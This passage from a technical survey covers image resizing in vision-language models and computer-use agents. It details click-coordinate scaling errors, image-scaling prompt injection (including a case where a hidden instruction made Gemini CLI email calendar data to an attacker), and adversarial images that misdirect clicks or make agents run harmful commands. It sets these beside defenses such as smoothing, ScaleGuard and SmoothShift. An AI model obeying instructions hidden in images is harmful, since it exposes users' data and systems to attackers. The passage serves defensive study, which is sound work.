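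Enlarging a shrunken image recovers only part of the lost accuracy. In tests by Li and colleagues, a model scored 53.2 percent on images shrunk to 448 pixels long. Doubling the size of these images with a program that fills in plausible detail raised the score to 55.8 percent, but the model scored 59.8 percent when the original images were shrunk only to 896 pixels. Placing the 448-pixel images on a blank 896-pixel canvas, which adds no information, raised the score almost as much as the program did, to 55.3 percent.

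Li and colleagues also trained a small version of Qwen2.5-VL on spatial questions with images of mixed sizes. Overall accuracy rose from 48.6 to 50.8 percent and RCE fell from 0.461 to 0.433, which they present as greater robustness. However, ACE fell only from 0.224 to 0.220, so most of the fall in RCE comes from dividing by a higher accuracy. The result is more encouraging than the LoRA experiment on clicks, but it is weak evidence that such training makes a model less sensitive to image size.

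### What developers advise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish instructions for developers whose agents operate computers. The companies differ mainly in how much they advise developers to shrink the screenshot.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested screenshot size | 1024×768 or 1280×720 for desktops, 1280×800 or 1366×768 for web applications | original size, or 1440×900 or 1600×900 if it has to shrink | 1440×900 in the sample code |
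| Scale of the model's coordinates | pixels of the screenshot it received | pixels of the screenshot it received | whole numbers from 0 to 999 in each direction |

In May 2026 Anthropic said the most valuable single improvement a developer could make was to shrink screenshots before sending them. At the time, its servers silently shrank any image above the size limit, so the model and the developer's software could be working with different sizes of the same screenshot. Its computer use tool now rejects oversized screenshots. The servers still shrink other oversized images by default, but developers can request an error message instead.

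At the "original" detail level, which OpenAI recommends for computer use, GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 30,000 patches of 32×32 pixels. A 3840×2160 screenshot needs 8,160 patches and goes through at full size, but a 7680×4320 screenshot would need 32,400, so the API would reject it. According to OpenAI, the default detail level depends on the model. If an agent doesn't set the level, GPT-5.5 receives full-size screenshots, within its limits, but GPT-5.4 receives them at "high", which shrinks large images. Switching models can therefore change the image size without any other change to the agent's code.

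Developers don't need to give Gemini the screen size, according to Google's *Computer use*. Google's 1,000-step coordinate scale stays valid if the software shrinks the screenshot evenly, but on a screen 3,840 pixels wide, neighboring values are almost 4 pixels apart.

Anthropic also reports that neither cutting the screenshot into tiles nor drawing a coordinate grid over it consistently improved results in its own tests. The crops in MVP did help, possibly because MVP centers them on the places that receive the most attention and then takes a vote.

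Anthropic's tests provide some evidence about how stronger agents handle scaling. Its models clicked markedly worse when screenshots exceeded the limits, and accuracy fell as the original screen got larger and the software had to shrink it more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 coped better with heavy shrinking than Claude Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 largely closed that gap. Anthropic published no figures, and newer versions have since replaced these models. Wang and colleagues found a drop of three to eight points under zoom, but they did not test commercial agents, so the result may not apply to those.

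### A wrong scale factor

Suppose a developer applies only Claude's limit of 1,568 pixels per side, overlooks the limit on visual tokens, and so expects a 1920×1080 screenshot to become 1568×882 instead of 1456×819. The target is a button at (1700, 950) on the screen:

1. In the image that the model receives, the button is at (1289, 720), and the model clicks there correctly.
2. The right conversion factor is 1920/1456, about 1.319, which gives (1700, 949) on the screen.
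3. The developer's factor is 1920/1568, about 1.224, which gives (1578, 882).

The click lands 122 pixels too far left and 68 pixels too high, although the model's output is correct. If a developer assumes that the image kept its full size, as it would on the high-resolution tier, and doesn't convert the coordinates, the click lands at (1289, 720), which is 411 pixels too far left and 230 too high.

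The error is proportional to the distance from the top left corner. With the wrong factor of 1.224, every coordinate comes out about 7 percent too small, so a click meant for (100, 50) lands at about (93, 46) and probably still hits its button. An agent with this fault would work in the menu bar but fail at the bottom right of a dialog box, where confirmation buttons often are. A tester might mistake this for poor model vision in one part of the screen. Clicking the four corners of a blank test page would distinguish the two causes, because a scaling error grows smoothly across the screen.

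The software should store the scaling factor it used to shrink a screenshot, because recalculating it later can give a different value. Anthropic's sample code for the computer use tool limits images to 1.15 million pixels, which turns a 1920×1080 screenshot into 1429×804. Anthropic's coordinates guide applies the limit on visual tokens instead, which gives 1456×819. Either size works, but shrinking the screenshot with one and converting the click coordinates with the other would move a click at the right edge of the screen by about 35 pixels. High-density displays add another factor, since a screenshot on a Mac with a Retina screen can have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system that the mouse uses.

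An agent can avoid many of these problems by not clicking on coordinates. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short programs that operate the browser. Such a program can find and press a button through the page's code, so neither the zoom level nor the screenshot size affects where the click lands. This works only when the program can access the page's code. In OpenAI's desktop example, the program moves the mouse to positions the model reads off a screenshot, so the same scaling errors can occur.

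## Images that change when they are downscaled

Shrinking a screenshot normally makes its details harder to read, but the small copy still shows the same page. However, someone who knows how a service shrinks images can prepare one that looks harmless to the user at full size but shows readable instructions once the service has reduced it for the model. The security company Trail of Bits published the best-known demonstration, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, in August 2025.

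Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. The main example from Trail of Bits used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line program for its Gemini models. The user gave the program an ordinary-looking image. The program shrank it without showing a preview, and instructions appeared in the smaller version for the model to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The model did this through Zapier, a service that connects apps.

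Gemini CLI can ask the user before the model uses an outside tool. It didn't ask here because Zapier's default configuration for the program sets trust=True, which approves every request in advance. The theft therefore depended on that setting as well as the hidden instruction.

Trail of Bits also got hidden text through to the model in five other places: Vertex AI Studio (Google's web console for developers), Gemini's web interface, Gemini's programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image even though the model received the downscaled one. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the attack works on these products.

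Neither the company's post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a reply from Google. A few weeks earlier, another security firm, Tracebit, had found a different way to steal data through Gemini CLI. According to SC Media, Google responded then that the program's security centers on sandboxing, which limits what software can do on the user's computer. Tracebit pointed out that the program runs without a sandbox by default. A sandbox might not have protected the calendar, since the data left through an online service that the user had connected on purpose. No public fix to the shrinking step is known.

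### A sheep that turns into a wolf

Scaling attacks predate today's chatbots. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues describe a 672×224-pixel picture they made that looks like a sheep. Most image classifiers of the time accepted only one input size, so software shrank the picture to 224×224 pixels, and the small version showed a wolf. The classifier labeled it "White Wolf", which was correct for the image it received. A scaling attack can therefore work on any model that uses the same resizing step, while most attacks on neural networks exploit weaknesses in the network itself.

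Xiao and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-recognition services that did not disclose how they resized images. Keeping the settings secret gives little protection, because only a limited number are plausible and the team needed at most 150 test images to search them. They then hid an image of a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labeled every one of them "sheep" or "goat". Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60 percent as "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began working on a fix, and Microsoft acknowledged it.

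The team imagined several uses for such images. An advertiser could get pictures of illegal drugs past an automatic content filter, or two people could see different wording in the same scanned contract because their browsers shrink images differently. In August 2020, TU Braunschweig (2020) quoted the computer scientist Konrad Rieck as saying that nobody had yet reported a real attack.

### Why some scaling methods resist

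Rieck's group worked out why the attack succeeds in Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*. To compute one pixel of the small image, the software places a window over the original and takes a weighted average of the pixels inside it. It then moves the window along by the scaling ratio, which is the factor by which each side shrinks. If the window is narrower than the step, the software skips the pixels in between, and they have no effect on the small image. An attacker can alter the few pixels that count and leave the rest alone, which is aliasing on purpose. For a window σ pixels wide and a scaling ratio β, both the same in each direction, the share of original pixels that count is at most

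(σ / β)²

Doubling the width and height of the original divides this share by four, and the attacker usually chooses the size of the original. The table applies the formula to an image that shrinks eightfold in each direction, for example from 4096 to 512 pixels, using the window widths that Quiring and colleagues found in three common software libraries.

| Scaling method | OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
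|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor (copies a single pixel) | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 6.3% | 100% |
| Bicubic | 25% | 100% |
| Area (plain average of a block) | 100% | 100% |

OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed windows of 1, 2 and 4 pixels for nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic scaling. Pillow widens its bilinear and bicubic windows in proportion to how much the image shrinks, so that neighboring windows overlap. However, Pillow's default in that version was nearest neighbor, so a developer could pick the safer library and still get the weakest method.

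Area scaling is the most resistant because it gives every pixel the same weight. Suppose a 4×4 block of white pixels is reduced to one pixel, and an attacker has turned one of the 16 black. Nearest-neighbor scaling returns black if it copies that pixel. Area scaling returns 239, which still looks white (255 is pure white). To get black, the attacker would have to blacken the whole block, which would be visible at full size.

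Quiring and colleagues hid photographs inside other photographs and asked 36 people what they saw. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the participants missed the hidden picture in most images once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they always noticed it. When the team tried to make the changes for Pillow less obvious, the attack never worked against bilinear scaling. It worked on one of 120 images against bicubic scaling, and the hidden picture was plainly visible in that image. Against area scaling, the attack still changed the image the classifier received, but it typically had to overwrite about half the pixels and never fewer than 28 percent.

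Most of this resistance depends on a person looking at the image. The original attack still changed the classifier's answer for 87 percent of images with Pillow's bilinear method, but a human observer would have noticed the attack. When an agent opens images on its own, no person is there to notice. The tests also used whole photographs. A short line of text takes up less of the image and only has to be legible, so it may be easier to hide than these results suggest.

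Screenshots are harder to attack this way than uploaded files. Reducing a 1920×1080 screenshot to 1456×819 has a ratio of 1.32, so even a two-pixel window touches every original pixel. For a 3840×2160 screenshot, the ratio is 2.64 and a two-pixel window uses up to 58 percent of the pixels. Both ratios are well below 5. The attacker also usually controls only one picture on the page and can't easily predict how it will line up with the sampling. The browser may shrink that picture first, and Xiao and colleagues found that mainstream browsers can reveal hidden images this way, but the person at the screen then sees the same altered picture as the agent. The larger risk for agents is an image file that goes straight to the model, such as an email attachment.

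### Repairing the shrinking step

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. A limit also helps when images must be shrunk, because it caps the scaling ratio. Suppose a service reduces images to 1,000 pixels a side, using a method that reads a two-by-two block of pixels for each output pixel. If it accepts uploads of 8,000 pixels a side, the blocks cover about 6 percent of the original. With a limit of 2,000, they can cover all of it. Nearest-neighbor scaling would still use only one pixel in four.

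The advice not to shrink images conflicts with Anthropic's advice that developers shrink screenshots to make clicks more accurate. The developer's own software does this shrinking, so it should use a resizing method that smooths properly. Anthropic found that common resizing algorithms gave identical results, which suggests that such a method reduces clicking accuracy little, if at all.

Researchers disagree about how much a developer can rely on the choice of scaling method. Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling. Trail of Bits warns that looking for the least vulnerable algorithm is not a robust approach, since attacks aren't limited to the three common methods it exploited. Area scaling weights all pixels equally, so it seems to protect against images that exploit skipped or underweighted pixels even when the attacker knows the method, but it doesn't protect against other kinds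 of attack.

Area scaling also leaves faint traces of the hidden picture, which can confuse a classifier. Quiring and colleagues therefore proposed a filter that repairs the image before an ordinary scaling method runs. The filter replaces each pixel that the scaling method will use with the median of its neighbors, excluding neighbors that the method will also use. Extreme values barely move a median, so an attacker has to change about half of a neighborhood to control it. None of the previously successful attacks worked against this filter, and the classifier gave its original answer for at least 99.6 percent of the attacked images. Attackers who knew about the filter had to change about 40 percent of the pixels in each neighborhood to succeed, and changing 20 percent already left obvious marks. The filter takes longer as the scaling ratio grows, but it was almost ten times faster than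 running the classifier.

A service can also look for suspicious images. Xiao and colleagues compared the brightness distribution of a picture before and after shrinking. The similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary photograph and 0.50 for the wolf disguised as a sheep. This comparison would probably miss a few words in a corner, because they would hardly change the distribution. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports stronger methods that perform well even when an attacker changes only a small part of the image.

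*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that probes the scaling method, its defense and the model together, and reports that most existing scaling defenses fail against it. The Braunschweig tests checked whether an attacker could make a complete second picture appear after downscaling. An attacker who also exploits the model's own errors may need a much smaller change, so a smoothing step that blocks hidden pictures may not block every image that fools the model.

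### Text that survives smoothing

Proper smoothing removes fine patterns, but text can also be hidden in coarse ones, just as a mosaic can look like scattered tiles up close and a face from across the room. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to blend the shapes of letters into busy textures such as foliage and woven fabric. They asked four commercial models to describe 300 of these images at 512×512 pixels and again after shrinking. An attack counted as successful if the model's description revealed the hidden instruction only for the smaller version.

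When images were shrunk to 64×64 pixels, the attack succeeded 58.8 percent of the time on average, ranging from 54.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 62.7 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus. The average fell to 17.7 percent at 128×128, 6.9 percent at 224×224 and 5.6 percent at 336×336. A 1456×819 screenshot has about 290 times as many pixels as a 64×64 image, so the attack is unlikely to work on an agent that reads whole screens. It is more relevant to software that sends thumbnails to a model.

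Zhao and colleagues then tried to defend an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a separate set of 100 images. Without a defense, 68 percent of the attacks succeeded. With each of area scaling, a median filter, blurring, JPEG compression and random masking, the success rate was between 67 and 69 percent. One would expect this if the letters are part of the image's coarse structure, which smoothing preserves.

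Their own defense, ScaleGuard, did better. It has the model read the 512-pixel image and nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three scaling methods, and rejects the image if text missing from the large version appears consistently in the small ones. On 70 new attack images, ScaleGuard lowered the success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 percent, and it rejected none of 70 harmless images. When the attack was adapted to ScaleGuard for one round, the defense lowered the rate from 42.5 to 15.0 percent on another 40 images. These rates depend heavily on what counts as recovering the instruction. Under a stricter rule, 15.7 percent of the first 70 attacks succeeded without a defense and 5.7 percent with ScaleGuard. The model must also read every image ten times, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure the delay.

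In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report much higher success rates after adjusting images step by step according to Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies, but their figures are hard to rely on. The success rate is 84.5 percent in the summary but 87 and 91 percent for two versions of the method in the results, all from 20 images. They also report 12 to 16 calls to the model per attempt, although successful attempts took 23 to 32 rounds on average and each round needs a call. They don't describe a control in which the altered images reach the model without downscaling, so some of the effect may have nothing to do with scaling.

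### Hidden text and obedient models

The calendar theft worked because the shrinking step hid the instruction from the user and the model treated text in a picture as if the user had written it. Fixing either fault would have prevented the theft, but neither fix covers every case. The sheep picture contains no instruction, so a model that never obeyed text in images would still see a wolf. And a perfect shrinking method would not stop an instruction written in plain sight, like the phrases that Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote across pictures to change GPT-4o's answers.

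For an agent that works unattended, obeying instructions found in images is the more serious fault, since an attacker has little reason to hide text when nobody is looking. Reports from July 2026 describe this as a continuing problem. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reports that the security company DeepKeep showed that an instruction in a picture that looks blank to people could make a model create an extra administrator account. Sood (2026), in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, describes research in which a harmless-looking image could lead coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

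Zhao and colleagues measured the two faults separately by placing their images on web pages that agents had to navigate. The table compares these images with baseline images.

| | Gemini 3 Flash: baseline | Gemini 3 Flash: new images | GPT-4o: baseline | GPT-4o: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reported the hidden instruction | 37.3% | 67.7% | 12.7% | 30.3% |
| Agent took a harmful action | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

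The agents read the text far more often than they acted on it. If each rate covers all 300 test cases, harmful actions rose from 7 to 12 and from 5 to 11, increases that could easily be due to chance. A rate of 4 percent would still matter for an image that thousands of agents load.

Showing the user exactly what the model receives addresses the first fault. Trail of Bits recommends such a preview whenever software transforms an image, including in command-line tools. It would help someone who uploads a picture to a chatbot and checks the preview, but it would help much less when an agent opens dozens of images during a task.

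Trail of Bits considers restrictions on the model's actions the strongest defense, especially a rule that text in an image can't trigger a sensitive tool without the user's explicit confirmation. This rule would have stopped the calendar theft however the text had reached the model. In a related defense, the action selector pattern, the model can choose only from a fixed list of actions. The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), a later talk on the same research, lists this pattern among the defenses covered. According to the abstract, attackers can also inject prompts through other processing steps, including dithering, which imitates missing colors with patterns of dots, and changes to audio.

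Requiring user confirmation before tool calls has limits too. A model that reads a doctored invoice can still tell the user to approve it without calling any tool. People who have to approve many steps may also stop reading the requests. An attacker who can change the configuration that stores the rule can bypass it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in April 2026 Google fixed a separate flaw in Gemini CLI, with the highest possible severity score, that let an outsider load malicious content as the program's configuration. Trail of Bits notes that earlier attacks on coding agents had already got around confirmation by changing configuration settings.

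## Adversarial images that depend on exact alignment

An adversarial perturbation is a set of tiny changes to an image's pixels that make a neural network give a different output. The changes look like faint noise to a person, if they are visible at all, and they never become recognizable, unlike the picture or sentence that a scaling attack reveals in the small copy. An attacker finds them with an optimization program that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to push the output toward the wrong answer. The program keeps each change within a limit, which researchers write as a fraction of 255, the highest value a color channel can take. Under a limit of 16/255, no value changes by more than about 6 percent of the full range.

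Because the optimization works on the exact pixels that the network will receive, a small shift of the image can spoil the attack.

### Making a click miss

An untargeted attack on a clicking model only has to make the click miss the right element, while a targeted attack has to move it to a place the attacker chose. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, tried both on ScreenSpot-v2 with two open models built for finding elements on a screen. Their untargeted attack distorted the output of the image encoder. On high-resolution screenshots, it turned 59 percent of OS-Atlas-Base-7B's correct clicks and 41 percent of UGround-V1-7B's into misses. Their targeted attack aimed for a region in the top left corner that covered 0.04 percent of the image, about 29×29 pixels on a 1920×1080 screen. It worked 0.4 percent of the time on OS-Atlas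 and 10 percent of the time on UGround. When the software limited images to about 200,000 pixels, the rates rose to 4 and 23 percent.

In *MissClick* (August 2026), Ran and Zhao got much higher rates by taking into account how the models write coordinates. Both models write each coordinate as digits on a scale from 0 to 1000. If the model should write 523, changing the last digit moves the click by at most 6 units, while changing the 5 to an 8 moves it by 300, nearly a third of the screen. Ran and Zhao concentrated on the digits that move the click farthest, whereas earlier attacks treated the coordinates like any other text.

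In this threat model, the attacker has full access to the model's weights and can change every pixel of the screenshot by up to 16/255, but can't change the instruction or the model. Each perturbation was computed for one screenshot and one instruction, and the results include only tasks that the model got right without an attack.

| Share of previously correct clicks that | OS-Atlas-Base-7B | UGround-V1-7B |
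|---|---|---|
| missed the right element, 2025 attack on the encoder | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| missed the right element, MissClick | 75.1% | 72.9% |
| hit the attacker's element, coordinates treated as ordinary text | 13.1% | 15.6% |
| hit the attacker's element, MissClick | 44.9% | 62.7% |

Ran and Zhao reran the 2025 attack and got results within a point of the original ones. The attacker's element was another element chosen at random from the same screen, typically about 20 times as large as the corner region in the 2025 test, so the two papers' targeted results are not comparable. In one example, the attack moved a click from a web shop's quantity field to the checkout button. With a limit of 4/255, on a smaller sample, MissClick still made about 54 percent of the clicks miss and sent 25 to 35 percent of them to the attacker's element.

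Ran and Zhao report how often the untargeted attack pushed a click off its intended element, but not how far the click moved. When the targeted attack succeeded, the click typically landed well under 1 percent of the screen's size from the center of the attacker's element, and when it failed, the click was typically about half a screen away. That is roughly the distance between the intended element and the attacker's, so many of the failed attacks may not have moved the click at all.

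Full access is a realistic assumption for open models, which anyone can download. But someone who posts a picture on a website controls only part of the screenshot and doesn't know what the user will ask. The perturbations also transferred poorly between models, although both descend from Qwen2-VL. Those computed for OS-Atlas made 17 percent of UGround's clicks miss, and those computed for UGround made 39 percent of OS-Atlas's clicks miss. Only 3 and 9 percent of clicks, respectively, hit the attacker's element. MissClick therefore shows how easily faint changes can disrupt the coordinates a model writes, but it is weak evidence that commercial agents, whose weights are secret, are at risk.

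### Three pixels and fourteen pixels

In *SmoothShift* (November 2026), Chen, Ouyang and Wu attacked VLMs that answer questions about photographs, then cyclically shifted the attacked images. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a wrong answer about an attacked image. Shifting the image by three pixels restored the correct answer, but shifting it by fourteen did not.

LLaVA-1.5's encoder uses 14-pixel patches, so the 14-pixel shift preserved the image's alignment with the patch grid and the three-pixel shift changed it. To check that the example was typical, Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B over a range of shifts on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. In all three models, most shifts restored much of the lost accuracy, but accuracy fell again at shifts of one and two patch widths. Accuracy on unattacked images stayed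 fairly stable under the same shifts.

Shifting the image by one patch changes which patches Qwen3.5 merges, but the attack worked again at that shift. The attack therefore seems to depend more on the pixels' positions within each patch than on how the model merges patches.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) found something similar in image classifiers in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* They replaced one 16-by-16-pixel square of a photograph, aligned with the patch grid, with a pattern computed to cause a wrong label.

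| Share of images misclassified | DeiT-tiny | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| Square in its original place | 63.3% | 61.5% |
| Square moved by 1 pixel | 2–3% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Square moved by 16 pixels in one direction | 28–29% | 8% |

Gu and colleagues describe the squares as still highly effective after a 16-pixel move. This is fair for DeiT-tiny but overstates the result for DeiT-small, where most of the effect was gone. Moving a square also changes which part of the photograph it covers, so alignment isn't the only difference.

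A short calculation shows why a one-pixel shift can do so much damage to the attack. The first step of the encoder computes each number in a patch's vector as a weighted sum of the patch's pixels. Suppose that a patch is a row of four pixels, the weights are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 4. The best choice is to give every change the same sign as its weight. If the attacker repeats these changes in every patch, a shift has the following effect:

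| | Changes to the four pixels | Change in the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | +4 −4 −4 +4 | 16 |
| Shifted by 1 pixel | +4 +4 −4 −4 | 0 |
| Shifted by 4 pixels | +4 −4 −4 +4 | 16 |

A color patch of 14 by 14 pixels has 588 values. An attacker can choose a tiny change to each value so that all 588 push the weighted sum in the same direction. After a shift, the changes are multiplied by different weights, and their effects largely cancel. The cancellation is less complete in a real encoder than in the example because neighboring pixels often have similar weights. Later layers also matter. Chen and colleagues found that the difference between the original and the attacked image grew from layer to layer in LLaVA-1.5's encoder and persisted in its language model.

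The encoder's sensitivity to patch-grid phase both helps and hinders the attacker. Each pixel has a fixed weight as long as the image stays in place, so the attacker can choose the most damaging change for each one, but those changes stop working when the image moves. The redesigned encoders give the same result after every cyclic shift, so shifting an adversarial image made for one of them would not stop it from working.

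Adversarial images can exist without phase sensitivity, since they also fool CNNs, which have no patch grid. In tests by Gu and colleagues, a single square fooled ResNet-50, a CNN, on 31 percent of images. The square stopped working after a one-pixel shift and, unlike on the transformers, didn't work again at 16 pixels.

### Shifting the image on purpose

If an attack works at only one alignment, a defender can shift the image slightly before the model sees it. With 14-pixel patches, a random shift has a 1 in 196 chance of preserving the attacker's alignment. For each image, SmoothShift randomly picks one of three mild smoothing filters and one of three movements (a cyclic shift, a rotation or a change of scale). It needs no training or extra runs of the model. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores with and without SmoothShift, under attacks limited to 4/255 by an attacker who doesn't know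 about the defense.

| Test | Clean images | Clean images, SmoothShift | Attacked images | Attacked images, SmoothShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (captions) | 115.13 | 114.25 | 14.95 | 101.94 |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 82.45 | 80.14 | 8.38 | 66.18 |
| TextVQA (questions about text) | 48.61 | 45.78 | 10.92 | 42.42 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 76.40 | 75.71 | 30.34 | 69.78 |
| Average | 80.65 | 78.97 | 16.15 | 70.08 |

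The averages combine accuracy on the two question tests with CIDEr scores on the two caption tests. CIDEr measures similarity to captions written by people and can exceed 100, so the averages are not percentages. The defense still recovers most of the score lost to the attack, though it lowers the average on clean images by 1.68 points. Its benefit shrinks as attacks get stronger but remains large. With a limit of 16/255, as in MissClick, the same average is 6.3 without the defense and 57.0 with it.

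Moving the image helps more than smoothing it. On attacked images, the average was 65.5 with only the movements and 46.3 with only the smoothing. SmoothShift also helped newer models, raising accuracy on attacked TextVQA images from 4.4 to 56.2 percent for Qwen3.5-4B and from 18.3 to 67.2 percent for InternVL3.5-4B.

Simple image processing also weakened Ran and Zhao's attack, though they didn't test shifts. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and a slight blur each cut the share of clicks that missed the right element from about 75 percent to between 13 and 21 percent, and the share that hit the attacker's element to below 5 percent. The processing itself probably causes some of the remaining misses, since JPEG compression lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.2 to 79.3 percent, a loss of about 6 percent of its correct clicks.

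### An attacker who expects the shift

A fairer test of a defense assumes that the attacker knows about it. Chen and colleagues first optimized attacks for one shift and tested them under that shift and others. The attacks worked best when the shifts matched and were generally weaker otherwise, so an attacker who knows the method but guesses the wrong shift gains little.

An attacker does better to look for a single perturbation that works across many random settings. Chen and colleagues tested this on TextVQA by averaging over up to 20 settings at each optimization step. This partially circumvented SmoothShift, and accuracy generally fell further as the attacker averaged over more settings, but it stayed above the undefended model's accuracy at perturbation limits of both 2/255 and 4/255. They plot these results without listing the numbers, so the 70.08 in the table is best read as the result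 against an attacker who is unaware of the defense. The tests also don't show how low accuracy would fall if the attacker averaged over hundreds of settings.

Attackers who put pictures on web pages can't choose where on the screen they appear, so the pictures have to work at different positions even when nobody is defending against them. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on an agent that operates Windows and is based on Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models. The altered picture covered about a seventh of the screen, either as part of the desktop background or as a post on a social media site. It was meant to make the agent run a harmful command, such as one that opens a pornographic website.

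Aichberger and colleagues optimized a picture for one screenshot and one user request, and it worked every time on that pair. It often worked with other requests, but never on a different screenshot. The picture stayed in the same place across screenshots and only the desktop icons or surrounding posts changed, so these attacks depend on more than alignment with the patch grid. The researchers then optimized a picture over 12 screenshots and 12 requests at once, which took at least nine times as many steps. It worked on every new combination when the agent always chose its most likely words, and in 75 to 90 percent of attempts when the agent chose words partly at random. It did not work on a model left out of the optimization.

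On real websites, a picture's position also changes. In *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for "Apple" twice on the Chinese shopping site JD.com, and the same product photograph appeared in different places, next to different items. When they varied images' positions and surroundings, earlier attacks almost never succeeded. Attack images they prepared on many simulated pages with varying layouts worked far better than the earlier ones on four open agents and six simulated websites. Their method, Chameleon, is unrelated to the image-scaling attack of the same name. It requires access to the model's weights, and many of the existing defenses they tried either failed to stop it or made the agent noticeably worse to use.

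The fragility of these attacks therefore gives an agent limited protection. Ordinary scrolling and resizing already change an image's alignment with the patch grid almost every time, so attacks that need one exact alignment fail without any special defense. A further random shift of a few pixels probably adds little against an attacker who has prepared the image for many positions. Nobody has tested SmoothShift against images prepared with Zhang and colleagues' method.

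### Undoing the shift for a click

Chen and colleagues tested captions, questions and image labels, none of which requires a location. An agent that clicks has to undo the shift in its answer. If the software moved the image s pixels to the right in a cyclic shift, and the model clicks at x′ in an image W pixels wide, the position in the unshifted image is

x = (x′ − s) mod W

The "mod W" handles content that wrapped around the edge, and the vertical coordinate works the same way. The other movements need more care. For example, rotating a 1456-pixel-wide screenshot by one degree around its center moves the content at the left and right edges up or down by about 13 pixels.

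Correcting a click for the shift is simple, but it assumes that the click moves exactly as far as the image did. GTA1-7B's clicks didn't always move that far when a border was added to a screenshot, so randomly shifting every screenshot could make individual clicks less predictable even if average accuracy stayed the same. Voting over several shifted copies, like the vote over bordered copies, might make clicks steadier and also weaken attacks, but nobody has tested this on attacked screenshots.

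Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, tested this combination on a related task, marking defects in photographs of industrial products. Their software runs the DINOv2 encoder on eight versions of each photograph, the original and seven that have lost up to seven rows and columns of pixels at the top and left. It stretches the eight resulting maps to the same size and takes the median at each point, so that one map with a wrong value has little influence. They also added a small network that cleans up the encoder's output. With a limit of 8/255 and four sample photographs of intact products, the scores for marking the defects, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

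| Collection of photographs | Clean, no defense | Clean, defended | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, defended | Attacker knows the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 92.4 | 91.9 | 11.3 | 64.4 | 64.9 |
| VisA | 92.5 | 91.3 | 20.7 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| MPDD | 90.5 | 84.4 | 5.9 | 59.2 | 52.1 |

Shifts without the additional network recovered less, reaching 40.1 on MVTec-AD and 62.0 on VisA under attack. In the last column, the informed attacker did worse than the uninformed one on two of the three collections. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack, so the informed attack was evidently not as strong as it could have been, and the column is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

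This method also locates things only roughly, because stretching a map does not move it back by the right amount. With a seven-pixel shift, points near the edges of the image can be up to seven pixels out of place. That hardly matters for outlining a scratch, but subtracting the exact shift would be better for clicking on a small icon.

Small text is another concern. SmoothShift lowered accuracy on clean TextVQA images by 2.8 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 1.6 for InternVL3.5-4B and 4.2 for Qwen3.5-4B. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, smoothing alone lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and the movements alone by 1.8, possibly because rotating and rescaling also blur the image. In Ran and Zhao's tests, a slight blur reduced clicking accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.2 to 80.8 percent for OS-Atlas and from 88.3 to 87.7 percent for UGround. Zhao and colleagues found that blur hurt OS-Atlas more than the three other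 kinds of ordinary noise they tested. These losses would probably be larger on the tiny icons in ScreenSpot-Pro, but nobody has measured them there.

The best version for an agent is therefore probably a shift by whole pixels without smoothing, rotation or rescaling, because it leaves every pixel value intact. It would protect somewhat less than a version that includes those changes, and an agent needs more protection than a chatbot because the agent takes a new screenshot after every action. If an attack works at 5 percent of the possible shifts and the software picks a new shift at random each time, a picture that stays on the screen for 20 steps has a 64 percent chance of working at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Keeping the same secret shift for the whole task would give the attack only one chance, but an attacker who can watch the agent's reactions might work out the shift.

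Shifting an image does not protect a model from being misled by its visible content, because the content stays the same. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes an attack that pastes harmless-looking icons onto screenshots to draw clicks away from the right element. The attack worked on 19 models from eight families and transferred almost perfectly between models. On the most resistant models, it succeeded 3.5 to 6.9 times as often as icons pasted at random.

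## Robot arms whose camera has moved

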